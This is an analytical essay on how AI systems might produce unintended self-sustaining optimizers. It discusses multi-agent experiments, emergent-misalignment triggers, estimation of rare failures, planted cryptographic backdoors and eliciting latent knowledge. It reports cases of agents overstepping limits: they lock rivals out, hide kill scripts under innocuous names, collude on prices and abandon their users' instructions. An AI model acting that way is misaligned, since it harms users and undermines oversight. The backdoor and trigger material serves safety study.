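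Patel's picture of one civilization rising from another's ashes is therefore half right. The written record of the first board was gone by the time the second appeared, so the agents inherited mostly the model's disposition. After 13 July, a later set of agents also inherited written material, because they found the old board and adopted its method of signing messages. Closing the channel removes what the agents wrote, and retiring the model removes the disposition, but a copy of either could start the process again. OpenAI eventually quarantined the weights.

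### Three agents and one server

The agents at OpenAI helped each other, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that didn't know about each other and ended up fighting. The researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. Anthropic had seen something similar in real use.

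All the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts, disguised their own programs as a rival's and installed scripts that repeatedly searched for competing programs and shut them down. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 gave its script a harmless-looking name to hide it from the others.

A simple model shows why this escalates without any hostility. Suppose each agent reinstalls its own version at random moments, agent i at an average rate of r_i times an hour. The version running at any given time is the one installed last, so agent i's version runs for a share

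r_i / (r_1 + r_2 + r_3)

of the time. If all three reinstall once an hour, each gets a third. An agent that doubles its rate gets half. When the others follow, everyone is back to a third, with twice as many interruptions. Each agent treats the others' work as a disturbance and compensates for it, as the pump controller did when the operators closed its valves.

The fight was an unforeseen result of three optimizers that people had started on purpose. It had no target of its own, and every agent would have been better off without it. But a script that keeps shutting down every rival program is a small optimizer, because it steers the server towards one state and restores that state after interference. The people in this scenario had asked only for a translated program, but they also got a process that defended the translation and could keep running after the agent had finished. This is close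 to the accident Gao describes, with the presence of another agent as the trigger, except that the agents built the scripts deliberately and a person who read one would have understood it.

A test with a single agent on the server would have missed all this, because the agent would have had no rival to fight. The outcome varied greatly between models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In several of these truces, the agents agreed to measure which version ran fastest and let the winner keep the server. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, which was a much better outcome than fighting but still one the users had not foreseen.

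In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. No single seller could have kept prices high alone. If the group had brought prices back up after one seller cut them, it would have been an optimizer that none of the sellers' owners had built. Anthropic describes no such test, but it would be easy to make one agent undercut the rest for a few rounds and see where prices settle.

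## How likely is it to happen by chance?

In a follow-up post, Gao made an argument, which Gao later withdrew, about an AI that uses best-of-n selection. Such an AI draws n candidate actions, scores them with a value model, and takes the one with the highest score. It is a weak optimizer and isn't trying to get round its safeguards. Gao argued that if vulnerable states are very easy to stumble into, even this AI will probably end up in one, without ill intent and perhaps without any idea of what will follow.

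In an update to the post, Gao no longer endorses this. Best-of-n needs a value model that can predict where actions lead. If it can, the engineers still have to elicit that knowledge, which is the ELK problem again. Gao adds that a system can hardly steer reliably towards vulnerable states without some model of which actions lead to them.

The retraction is mostly right about steering, but the original claim didn't depend on it. If three in ten of the available actions led to vulnerable states, an AI that chose at random would soon take one. Such actions may also score higher for an unrelated reason. In the water company example, letting the AI run the pumps without the check saved more electricity. A value model that measured only electricity would give the unchecked version a higher score, even if the model contained no representation of the check.

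ELK helps with neither case, because it can extract only what a model knows. In *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, Gao had noticed that an action may lead to the removal of the safeguards even though the model doesn't think it will. Gao admitted having little idea how often that would happen, even to the nearest order of magnitude.

### Blind chance and best-of-n

Here, an action is vulnerable only if it creates a new way for some trigger to set off a harmful optimizer. Counting every action that leads to a vulnerable state would include nearly everything, since an earthquake could still flood a town after its pump bearings are replaced. Let q be the share of candidate actions that are vulnerable. Nobody knows q, so the values below are illustrations.

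If an AI takes k actions independently and at random, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each action independently has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of triggering an optimizer (q = 10^-8), the chance of at least one accident in a hundred million actions (k = 10^8) is about 63 percent. With a tenth as many actions it is 9.5 percent, and with ten times as many it is 99.995 percent. The risk is therefore negligible for an AI that designs one water network a month, but not for one that answers a billion questions a day.

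Best-of-n can pick a vulnerable action only if at least one of the n candidates is vulnerable. The chance that a single choice is vulnerable is therefore at most

1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq.

So selection multiplies the base rate q by at most n. If the score is unrelated to vulnerability, selection doesn't change the rate. Between these extremes, the result depends on where vulnerable actions rank. If they all fall in the top tenth by score, they make up 10q of that tenth. The best of 100 candidates almost always comes from the top tenth, so the rate rises about tenfold. The table gives other cases for n = 100 and q = 10^-8.

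| Where vulnerable actions rank by score | Base rate multiplied by | Chance of at least one in a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with no pattern | 1 | 1% |
| Within the top tenth | 10 | 9.5% |
| Within the top hundredth | 63 | 47% |
| Always above every other action | 100 | 63% |
| Within the bottom half | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the last row, selection protects people, because an action that scores badly is hardly ever chosen over 99 others. An engineer who could make the score fall whenever an action removed a safeguard would get this protection without understanding any triggers.

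The bound is reassuring only while n is small. Each doubling of n adds one bit of selection, so best-of-100 applies fewer than seven bits. At 27 bits, n is above 10^8 and the bound no longer rules anything out. Training a large neural network almost certainly applies far more selection than that. If the training rewarded some feature that vulnerable actions share, such as skipping a slow check, the AI might take such actions routinely, even with no information about the triggers. Gao's retraction seems too strong here, because a system can steer towards vulnerable states by steering towards something that usually accompanies them.

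### One stuck loop a day

*Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* makes a similar calculation for its imaginary company. One output in 100,000 is bad, and one in 100,000 of those bad outputs leaves the loop stuck on similar text. Customers run the model 10 billion times a day, so the average number of loops that get stuck each day is

10^-5 × 10^-5 × 10^10 = 1.

That makes 365 a year, which the post rounds to "about 300". The company ran a billion tests before release, which would have included 0.1 such events on average, so it had only about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one.

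Multiplying the two rates is valid even if they aren't independent, because the second is the share of bad outputs that persist. But the post's writer invented all the numbers, and the second rate has the least support. If one bad output in 100 persisted, a thousand loops would get stuck every day. If one in 10 billion did, the company could expect its first stuck loop in about 270 years. The post also gives no rate for how often a stuck loop starts others. If one in a thousand did, then at the post's other rates the first would take nearly three years on average.

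Failures also tend to cluster, because thousands of customers type almost the same request and the same weights produce all the answers. Suppose that 100 million answers fall into 10,000 groups of 10,000 near-copies, and that each group has a 10^-8 chance of being vulnerable as a whole. The expected number of vulnerable answers is still one, but the chance of getting any drops from 63 percent to 0.01 percent, and if there are any, there will be 10,000 of them.

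Uncertainty about q has a similar effect. If q is equally likely to be zero or 2 × 10^-8, its average is still 10^-8, but the chance of at least one vulnerable answer in 100 million is 43 percent instead of 63 percent.

Rare, large accidents can be worse than frequent, small ones. When one region's pump controller drains a reservoir, its engineers can warn everyone else who bought the design. But if 10,000 regions had bought it and publishing the factors of RSA-2048 triggered the failure, all the controllers could fail on the same afternoon, before a warning could help.

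### How rare are working optimizers?

A working optimizer is intricate, and randomly combined parts rarely work, which is a good reason to expect a small q. Researchers have measured how rarely in Avida, a simulated world where short programs built from a set of 26 instructions compete for space and processing time. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions. Of these, 914, or one in 228 million, could copy themselves and produce offspring that did the same. No program of five, six or seven instructions could. All 914 contained the three instructions for reserving memory, copying an instruction into it and splitting off the result.

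Avida is a favorable case because its designers supplied those three instructions for the purpose. Its rate of about 4 × 10^-9 is close to the q used above only by coincidence.

But people easily overestimate how much an optimizer's intricacy protects them from producing one by chance. Avida's designers wrote their first replicators by hand because they assumed that chance would never produce one. A standard replicator has 15 instructions, each drawn from a set of 26. If every instruction had to be exactly right, a random program would match it with a probability of 26^-15, or about 6 × 10^-22. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, generated a billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators. That is about 100 trillion times the calculated rate, because many different programs can replicate.

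They express this as an amount of information. If a share P of all programs works and there are D possible instructions, the information needed is

I = −log_D P.

For 58 in a billion and D = 26, I is about 5.1. So a replicator of 15 instructions needs only about five instructions' worth of information, and the rest can vary. Arguing that a particular dangerous machine is too complicated to arise by accident repeats the mistake of counting all 15 instructions. The relevant figure is the share of all possible machines that would do something comparably bad, which is much harder to guess.

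Random programs are also a poor guide to what an AI produces. If every letter is equally likely, a random seven-letter string should spell "origins" about once in eight billion tries. When Adami and LaBar drew each letter as often as it occurs in English, the word appeared twice in a billion. A language model is biased far more strongly than this towards programs that work, because it has learned from programs that people wrote to be useful, including many that run in the background and restart themselves after a crash.

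The intricacy argument hardly applies to the pump controller. The engineers asked for a controller and the AI competently designed one, so it didn't have to arise by chance. For accidents of this type, q is the share of working controllers with a subtly wrong target. That share could be one in a hundred even though self-copying programs are rare.

### Why most accidents fizzle

An optimizer that starts by chance will often die out quickly. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) searched three billion random Avida programs and found many that divided once, into two programs that couldn't divide again. Even a process that grows on average can die out. Suppose each copy leaves 1.1 copies on average, and that the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Starting from a single copy, the process dies out about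 82 percent of the time. If it starts ten separate times, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one attempt survives. Early deaths reduce the rate by a factor of five or six in this example, which is small compared with the uncertainty of many powers of ten in q.

When LaBar and colleagues let 170 randomly found replicators evolve in Avida for a thousand generations, all but about 3 percent at least doubled their fitness. Most of the replicators also made faulty copies of themselves even with the mutation rate set to zero, which gave selection variety to work on. Self-improvement is less dependable in AI agents. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents*, a Massachusetts General Hospital study of clinical AI systems, reported that an agent can get worse the more it tries to improve itself.

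Building a self-sustaining program out of AI models has so far taken deliberate work. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that uses language models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers to find its next targets. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge, the Vector Institute and the company ServiceNow built it, and according to Clark it needed a well-designed harness, the software that connects the models to everything else. This supports the view that such a program is unlikely to arise by chance. But anyone can download the kind of models it used, so only the harness would have to arise by accident.

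Competition can also stop a new optimizer. One commenter on the stable-loops post argued that people need to fill "all the ecological space" with systems they can control, leaving no room for a runaway one. C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one world, let them compete and evolve, and repeated this 200 times. The eventual winners descended from replicators in a small region of the possible programs, so most of the 914 had little chance. This gives some support to the commenter, but the contest favored whatever copied itself fastest, whether or not it was harmless. The competitors that protect people are those that people have chosen for the purpose, such as virus scanners and spending limits.

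### Do lucky accidents build on one another?

A long chain of accidents is much more likely if each one makes the next easier. Two people argued about this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an older forum discussion. The proposer wanted an AI that would learn how the world works, for example from videos and documents, without any information about itself or the effects of its actions. It couldn't plan to change the world through its answers, because its world model would contain nothing it recognized as its own action.

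The proposer distinguished a rock, a population of bacteria and a person. A rock's actions lead to good results no more often than chance. Bacteria find a useful change by chance but then tend to repeat it. A person can use foresight to choose a useful action from the start. The proposer considered only foresight about the real world unusually dangerous, because disasters such as an AI seizing the power grid would be astronomically unlikely to happen by luck.

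The critic answered with a program whose only purpose is to fill computer memory with zeros, and which has no information about anything except memory. After filling its own memory, it finds by chance a security flaw that lets it write to memory belonging to other programs. Then it happens to use the network and finds that certain requests bring back lots of zeros. It sends so many of these requests that it overloads other computers, in effect a denial-of-service attack. Later in the story, the program disables the internet and all radio communication, and finally radiation kills all life on Earth. The critic concedes that this takes a lot of luck, but argues that evolution is an equally simple process and has produced some very complex results.

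The comparison with evolution depends on whether the process keeps each lucky step. Suppose a disaster takes m steps, each with a chance p of succeeding per try. If all the steps must succeed in the same try, the average wait is 1/p^m tries, but if the process keeps each success and continues from there, the average is m/p. For five steps with a one in a thousand chance each, the averages are 10^15 tries and 5,000 tries.

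Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested whether programs in Avida would evolve an operation called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree. The shortest program they could write for EQU had 19 instructions. In one set of 50 populations, programs earned extra processing time for EQU and for eight simpler operations, and 23 populations evolved EQU. In another 50, programs earned extra time only for EQU, and no population evolved it, although these populations tried more different programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

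No single step was necessary. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler operations, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. In three of the original 23 successful populations, EQU depended on the mutation just before it, which had made the program worse.

By this standard, the first half of the critic's story, in which the program disrupts a network, is fairly plausible. Accessing more memory and sending network requests both bring the program more zeros, which rewards it for repeating them. It would need some luck not to crash the computer by erasing the operating system, as the critic partly admits. The second half, in which the program ends life on Earth, is much less plausible. Once the attack has brought the network down, no more zeros arrive, and radiation doesn't fill any memory. Nothing rewards the program for going further, so it would have to make all the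 remaining steps together by luck, like the populations that earned nothing until they reached EQU.

The program must also keep learning while it runs. The proposer argued that optimization requires some way for an action's consequences to make that action more frequent. A model with fixed weights and no memory between answers has no such mechanism. Another participant replied that the mechanism could exist outside the program. If developers run many prediction projects and some happen to be biased in ways that keep them from being cancelled, those biases will become more common among the older projects, even if no program has learned anything. The proposer compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera to the next, which worries nobody. The comparison holds as long as the engineers can see what they are copying, which is possible with a camera lens but not with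 the weights of a neural network.

### What would measure q?

Researchers could directly estimate how often unforeseen optimizers are already running by taking a random sample of the AI-written programs and designs that people use. They would interrupt each one, record whether it returns to the same outcome, and ask its users whether they wanted that outcome. The estimate would be the share of the sample that returned to an outcome no user wanted.

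The effect of best-of-n is easier to measure, because researchers don't have to wait for accidents. For each of several thousand tasks, they could draw 100 candidate answers and flag any that contain a warning sign, such as a background job that restarts itself or a missing safeguard. If 1 percent of all candidates have such a sign but 10 percent of the top-scoring ones do, selection multiplies the rate by ten. Repeating this with other models would show whether they fail on the same tasks.

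The invented rate in the stable-loops post would also be easy to check. At the post's first rate, a billion tests would produce about 10,000 bad outputs. The company could feed each one back to the model and count how many lead to more bad outputs. If one in 100 did, it would see about 100 cases. If none did, the company would need a larger sample or statistical methods for rare outputs to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in ten million.

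Accidents with hidden triggers are harder to count, because an observer sees only those whose triggers have already occurred. Suppose every vulnerable product has a 5 percent chance each year of meeting its trigger. After three years, only 14 percent of them will have gone wrong, so the number of vulnerable products is about seven times the number observed. Making that correction requires knowing the yearly chance, which will differ between products. Nobody can estimate it from the record of a machine whose trigger is the factors of RSA-2048. Even with the pump controller, the engineers would have learned little from five uneventful years except that regions seldom join their pipes.

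## Can hidden triggers be found in advance?

Engineers would rather find triggers before they cause accidents, but three obstacles make this difficult. There are too many possible inputs to test, so testers try the ones they think of. Some triggers cannot be found by any practical computation. And nobody has a scientific model of the world that is both detailed enough to include the danger and simple enough to analyse.

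### Too many inputs to try

Nobody can test even a small language model exhaustively. If its vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, there are about 10^154 different inputs of 33 tokens, which is the length of a sentence or two. Testers therefore take a sample. If n random inputs produce no failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failure is

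(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^-3 ≈ 0.05.

A million clean tests still allow three failures in a million, and the figure applies only to inputs like the ones in the sample.

Deliberate searching finds failures much faster than random sampling. Researchers who trained a filter to keep injuries out of computer-written stories estimated that 0.003 percent of the sentences it let through still contained one. At that rate, people would have to read about 30,000 random samples to find a failure. Contractors with special search tools produced one every 13 minutes. Training the filter on several thousand such failures raised that time to 26 minutes. The failure rate on random samples fell only to about 0.002 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the contractors always knew they had to get an injury past the filter. Someone looking for the trigger in a pump controller would first have to guess what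 kind of event it was.

### Triggers that nobody chose

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on many other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three of the methods developers have for suppressing this effect and found that the bad behaviour often survived, but only in contexts that resembled the training.

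In one experiment, researchers generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture that was 20 percent poisonous fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do on a boring road trip. When the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, and when the road trip became a fishing trip, 8.7 percent were.

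The gap was wider with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to write each answer as a Python text string raised the rate to 25 percent. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the Python instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

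The oddest triggers came from inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that accounts for an unwanted behaviour, hoping that the model won't show the behaviour without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each copy its name, using the unusual answer format of the 90 examples. Without the instruction, most copies rarely or never answered "Hitler", and with it they nearly always did. But some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. When told to be funny when roleplaying, some copies never answered "Hitler" and others did so up to 90 percent of the time. The copies differed only in the random choices made during training, so a tester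 who found a trigger in one couldn't count on it working in another.

The researchers put the bad data in on purpose but didn't choose all the triggers, so these experiments are more like an accident than studies of planted triggers are. They think someone who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess the cues. Seeing the data makes guessing much easier, because most of the cues resembled the data or the added instruction. The models misbehaved only by giving bad answers to questions, and none of them kept steering towards an outcome in these tests.

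Screening the training data for bad examples wouldn't be enough, because good examples can have a similar effect. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on behaviour that was appropriate in one setting and tested them in another where it wasn't. For example, scientists should keep research data so that others can check the results, but a mobile app shouldn't keep its users' sensitive data in the same way. Farmers select animals by sex, but employers shouldn't select people that way. A third set of examples gave factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs, and the test questions were about human safety. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the matching examples.

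| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

On a general test for emergent misalignment, none of the trained models scored above 2 percent. In the privacy case, general safety examples didn't reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one. Good answers from the affected field helped, so developers could largely fix the problem once they knew where it was. These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the privacy questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

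The pump controller failed in much the same way, since its pressure rule had worked well in the old network. Bakman and colleagues also found that the models represented the training and test questions similarly from the start, so training shifted both in the same direction. Testers who can inspect the model's internals and have a list of questions to compare could therefore look for trouble among the questions it represents much like its training data.

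### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers who can't find a rare failure may still be able to estimate how often it will happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a precise problem. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that equals 1 when an output is bad, the task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

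when this is too small for plain sampling to detect. They used three tiny language models and counted one particular token as the bad output. Running each model 4.3 billion times on random inputs gave them reference values between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which the bad output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Each bad output counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original probability of the input. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draws give the bad output, and each of those 100 inputs was 100 million times as likely under q as under p. The estimate is then

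(100/1,000) × 10^-8 = 10^-9.

Importance sampling works only if its search finds some inputs that cause the bad output. Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of that output without such inputs. In its main version, it records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the bad output. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both methods did better than plain sampling.

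Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for examples, because a search can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2^-256 that a given input will produce it. Similar reasoning gives a minute probability that a random text contains the factors of RSA-2048. That probability doesn't help in planning for the trigger, because the factors will appear when somebody computes them rather than by chance.

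In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They start with a population of simulated internal states, keep those that come closest to producing the bad output, make altered copies of them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If one in ten gets past each of nine thresholds, the probability is 10^-9. On the same tiny models, this method was less biased than recombining records, which tended to overestimate. Testers may still prefer the higher estimates if missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu warn that their method may count internal states that no text could produce, that nobody knows whether it works on large models, and that it can't certify a model as safe. They also describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues, which makes a model more likely to misbehave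 by altering its internal activity and then corrects for the alteration. Angell's method needs far fewer samples than asking the same question repeatedly.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked with much larger models. They measured each query's chance of producing a bad answer, which can be small without being zero, and studied how the highest chance rises as the number of queries grows. They found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, where Q(n) is the chance of a bad answer that only one query in n reaches. Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −log Q(n) by roughly the same number. For example, if the worst of 100 queries produces a bad answer once in 10^8 tries and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^4, the exponent has halved. The worst of 10,000 should then produce one once in 100 tries, and the worst of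 100,000 once in ten.

In tests that mostly involved attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. This method could have helped the company with the stuck loops, whose problem was a rare event among billions of similar requests. It wouldn't have helped the water engineers, because it assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tests, and their six years of data from the old network contained no mild version of a merger to extrapolate from.

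### Triggers that cryptography can hide

A malicious developer can make a trigger impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for programs that sort inputs into two classes. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or refuses loans, and the company hides a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then get an application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

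One version uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature s for any message m, and everyone else can check the signature with a public key but can't forge one. The company treats part of each application as a message and part as a signature, and changes the honest program h to

h′(m, s) = the opposite of h(m, s) if s is a valid signature of m, and h(m, s) otherwise.

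Without the secret key, no practical computation can find any application on which h and h′ differ. This holds even for someone who can read the code, although they may notice that it checks signatures. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

A second version hides the backdoor even from people who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling this distribution from the one an honest company would use would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for networks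 with one hidden layer and left open whether the proof extends to other common ways of training.

These results matter more for sabotage than for accidents. They show that somebody can build a trigger that nobody else can find, but not that ordinary training ever produces one, and it is hard to see how a model would acquire a signature scheme by chance. Naturally occurring adversarial examples are small changes to an input that make a classifier misclassify it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone can potentially find and use these, whereas using a planted backdoor requires the key.

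A perfectly hidden trigger of this kind is also very unlikely to go off by accident. If no practical computation can produce a valid signature without the key, droughts and typing errors won't produce one either. A trigger can go off by accident only if something in the world produces it, as happened with the joined pipes and might one day happen with the factors of RSA-2048.

The proofs show that if the cryptographic assumptions hold, any practical program meant to recognize every network with a hidden trigger will be wrong about some of them.

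### No program can judge every program

Even a computer with unlimited time couldn't judge every program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. They start from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops or runs forever. The proof has three steps:

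1. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) could always tell whether program R harms people when it runs on data D.
2. Write a program HaltHarm(T, I) that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. It causes harm exactly when T stops.
3. Apply Harm to HaltHarm(T, I). The answer reveals whether T stops, for any T and I. Turing showed that no program can do this, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't justify the paper's title, because it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that developers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can build an AI from parts with proven properties, combine the parts in ways that preserve those properties, and require the AI to stop within a fixed number of steps. A neural network that does a fixed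 amount of arithmetic on an input of L bits always stops, so in principle all 2^L inputs could be checked. A computer can check the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs, but there are about 10^301 possible 1,000-bit inputs, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues add that a network run in a loop, as in agents, is no longer guaranteed to stop unless the developers also limit the number of iterations.

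Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs but rejected them. They accept that engineers can verify software for tasks such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input, and that problems such as epidemics and poverty are too broad for programs simple enough to verify. This objection applies better to the AI in the box than to its products. A pump controller reads a limited number of gauges and moves a limited number of valves, so the region could insist on a design simple enough to check.

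The engineers would still need to decide what to prove. Melo and colleagues assume a function that determines whether each output is acceptable, and they admit that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Engineers could prove that the controller never closes a valve faster than the pipes can withstand. To prove that it never leaves a neighbour without water, they would need a correct model of the enlarged network, which didn't exist when the controller was built.

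### A model rich enough to contain the danger

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) asks what a model of the world would need to be useful for judging an argument about AI risk. It examines the argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction, without taking a side on whether this is true. To illustrate the method, the paper imagines Bob arguing that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't test his argument, however accurate it is in other ways.

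For the argument about AI, they arrive at four requirements:

- Things people care about, such as harm, must be made up of more basic things. A world in which the AI simply chooses between "help" and "harm" is no use.
- Almost everything in the world must be open to change or dismantling.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- At least one feature must be present that could let the AI get round its restrictions: other agents or powerful optimizers that respond to it, the ability to copy itself, safeguards that are themselves part of the world, or processes that its designer didn't know about.

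The modellers must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. A rigorous proof would require experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal the AI might have, and to prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some forms of poker but not for the real world, and each requirement on the list seems to make it harder. Experiments could replace proofs, but they might involve building ever more powerful AI, which is the source of the danger. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction even if it is real.

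They present this only as a possibility and add that smaller parts of the question might be manageable separately. Their conclusion also applies better to extinction than to milder accidents. Studying a controller that drains a reservoir doesn't require an extremely powerful AI, and a simulated water network can easily include an empty reservoir. The hard part of simulating an accident is including the process that the designer didn't know about, because modellers can't deliberately include something nobody has thought of. One team could hide an extra process in a simulated world while another tests designs there. This would measure how often testers miss processes that somebody else has thought of, but they would probably miss a larger share of those that nobody has thought of.

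### From a model's inputs to the world

None of the studies of rare outputs estimates the chance of a harmful state of the world. Wu and Hilton name interaction with the external world as something their experiments leave out. On paper, the extension is simple. With H(w, t) = 1 if trigger t leads from state w to harm, as before, the engineers would estimate

Pr[H(w, t) = 1], with t drawn from a distribution of triggers,

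using rollouts instead of runs of a language model.

The chain of thresholds looks like the best candidate, since physicists originally used the general technique on simulated particles. The water engineers could simulate thousands of years of operation, keep the runs in which the neighbour's reservoirs fell lowest, vary those runs, and repeat with a lower threshold. If reservoirs partly drain before they empty, the engineers would find an empty one much sooner than by random sampling. The method would fail for the factors of RSA-2048, which have no near misses. Recombining records of internal activity would make sense only if the world model were itself a neural network.

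All these methods depend on the distribution that the engineers write down. A good method may find the danger if the distribution includes mergers between regions, even with a probability of one in a million, but no number of rollouts will produce a merger if the distribution leaves them out. For language models, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. That is feasible for text, because every text is a string of tokens from a known vocabulary, but nobody has a comparable vocabulary for everything that might happen to a water network.

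## What could lower the risk, and how far does each remedy reach?

Engineers who can't list everything that might happen to a water network could ask the AI that designed its pump controller. The AI's world model may already contain the fact that holding the pressure at one station would drain a neighbour's reservoirs if their pipes were connected. Getting such facts out of a model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and Gao's partial solution depends on solving it.

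### Asking the AI

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021), imagines a diamond in a vault called SmartVault. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and feed the camera a false picture that looks just as good on the screen. The model that predicts what the camera will show must somehow represent the tampering to make its prediction. The developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that its answers will also be true in harder cases.

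Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the vault into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the screen would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when a theft is clever enough to fool people. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

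In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had published the report, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* describe one idea that uses pairs of imaginary worlds. The camera shows the same picture in both, but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, so the developers would reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could earn this reward by basing its answers on any hidden difference between the worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

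Gao gives two reasons why asking about vulnerable states is harder than asking about diamonds. First, the engineers have to ask whether the AI's current action creates a new way for some trigger to cause harm. Asking whether the AI would kill everyone if it saw the factors of RSA-2048 isn't enough, because the AI might remove the whole questioning setup before the factors appeared. Second, when nobody can simulate the trigger, training can't include an example with the right answer, so honesty about such cases would depend entirely on how the reporter happens to generalize.

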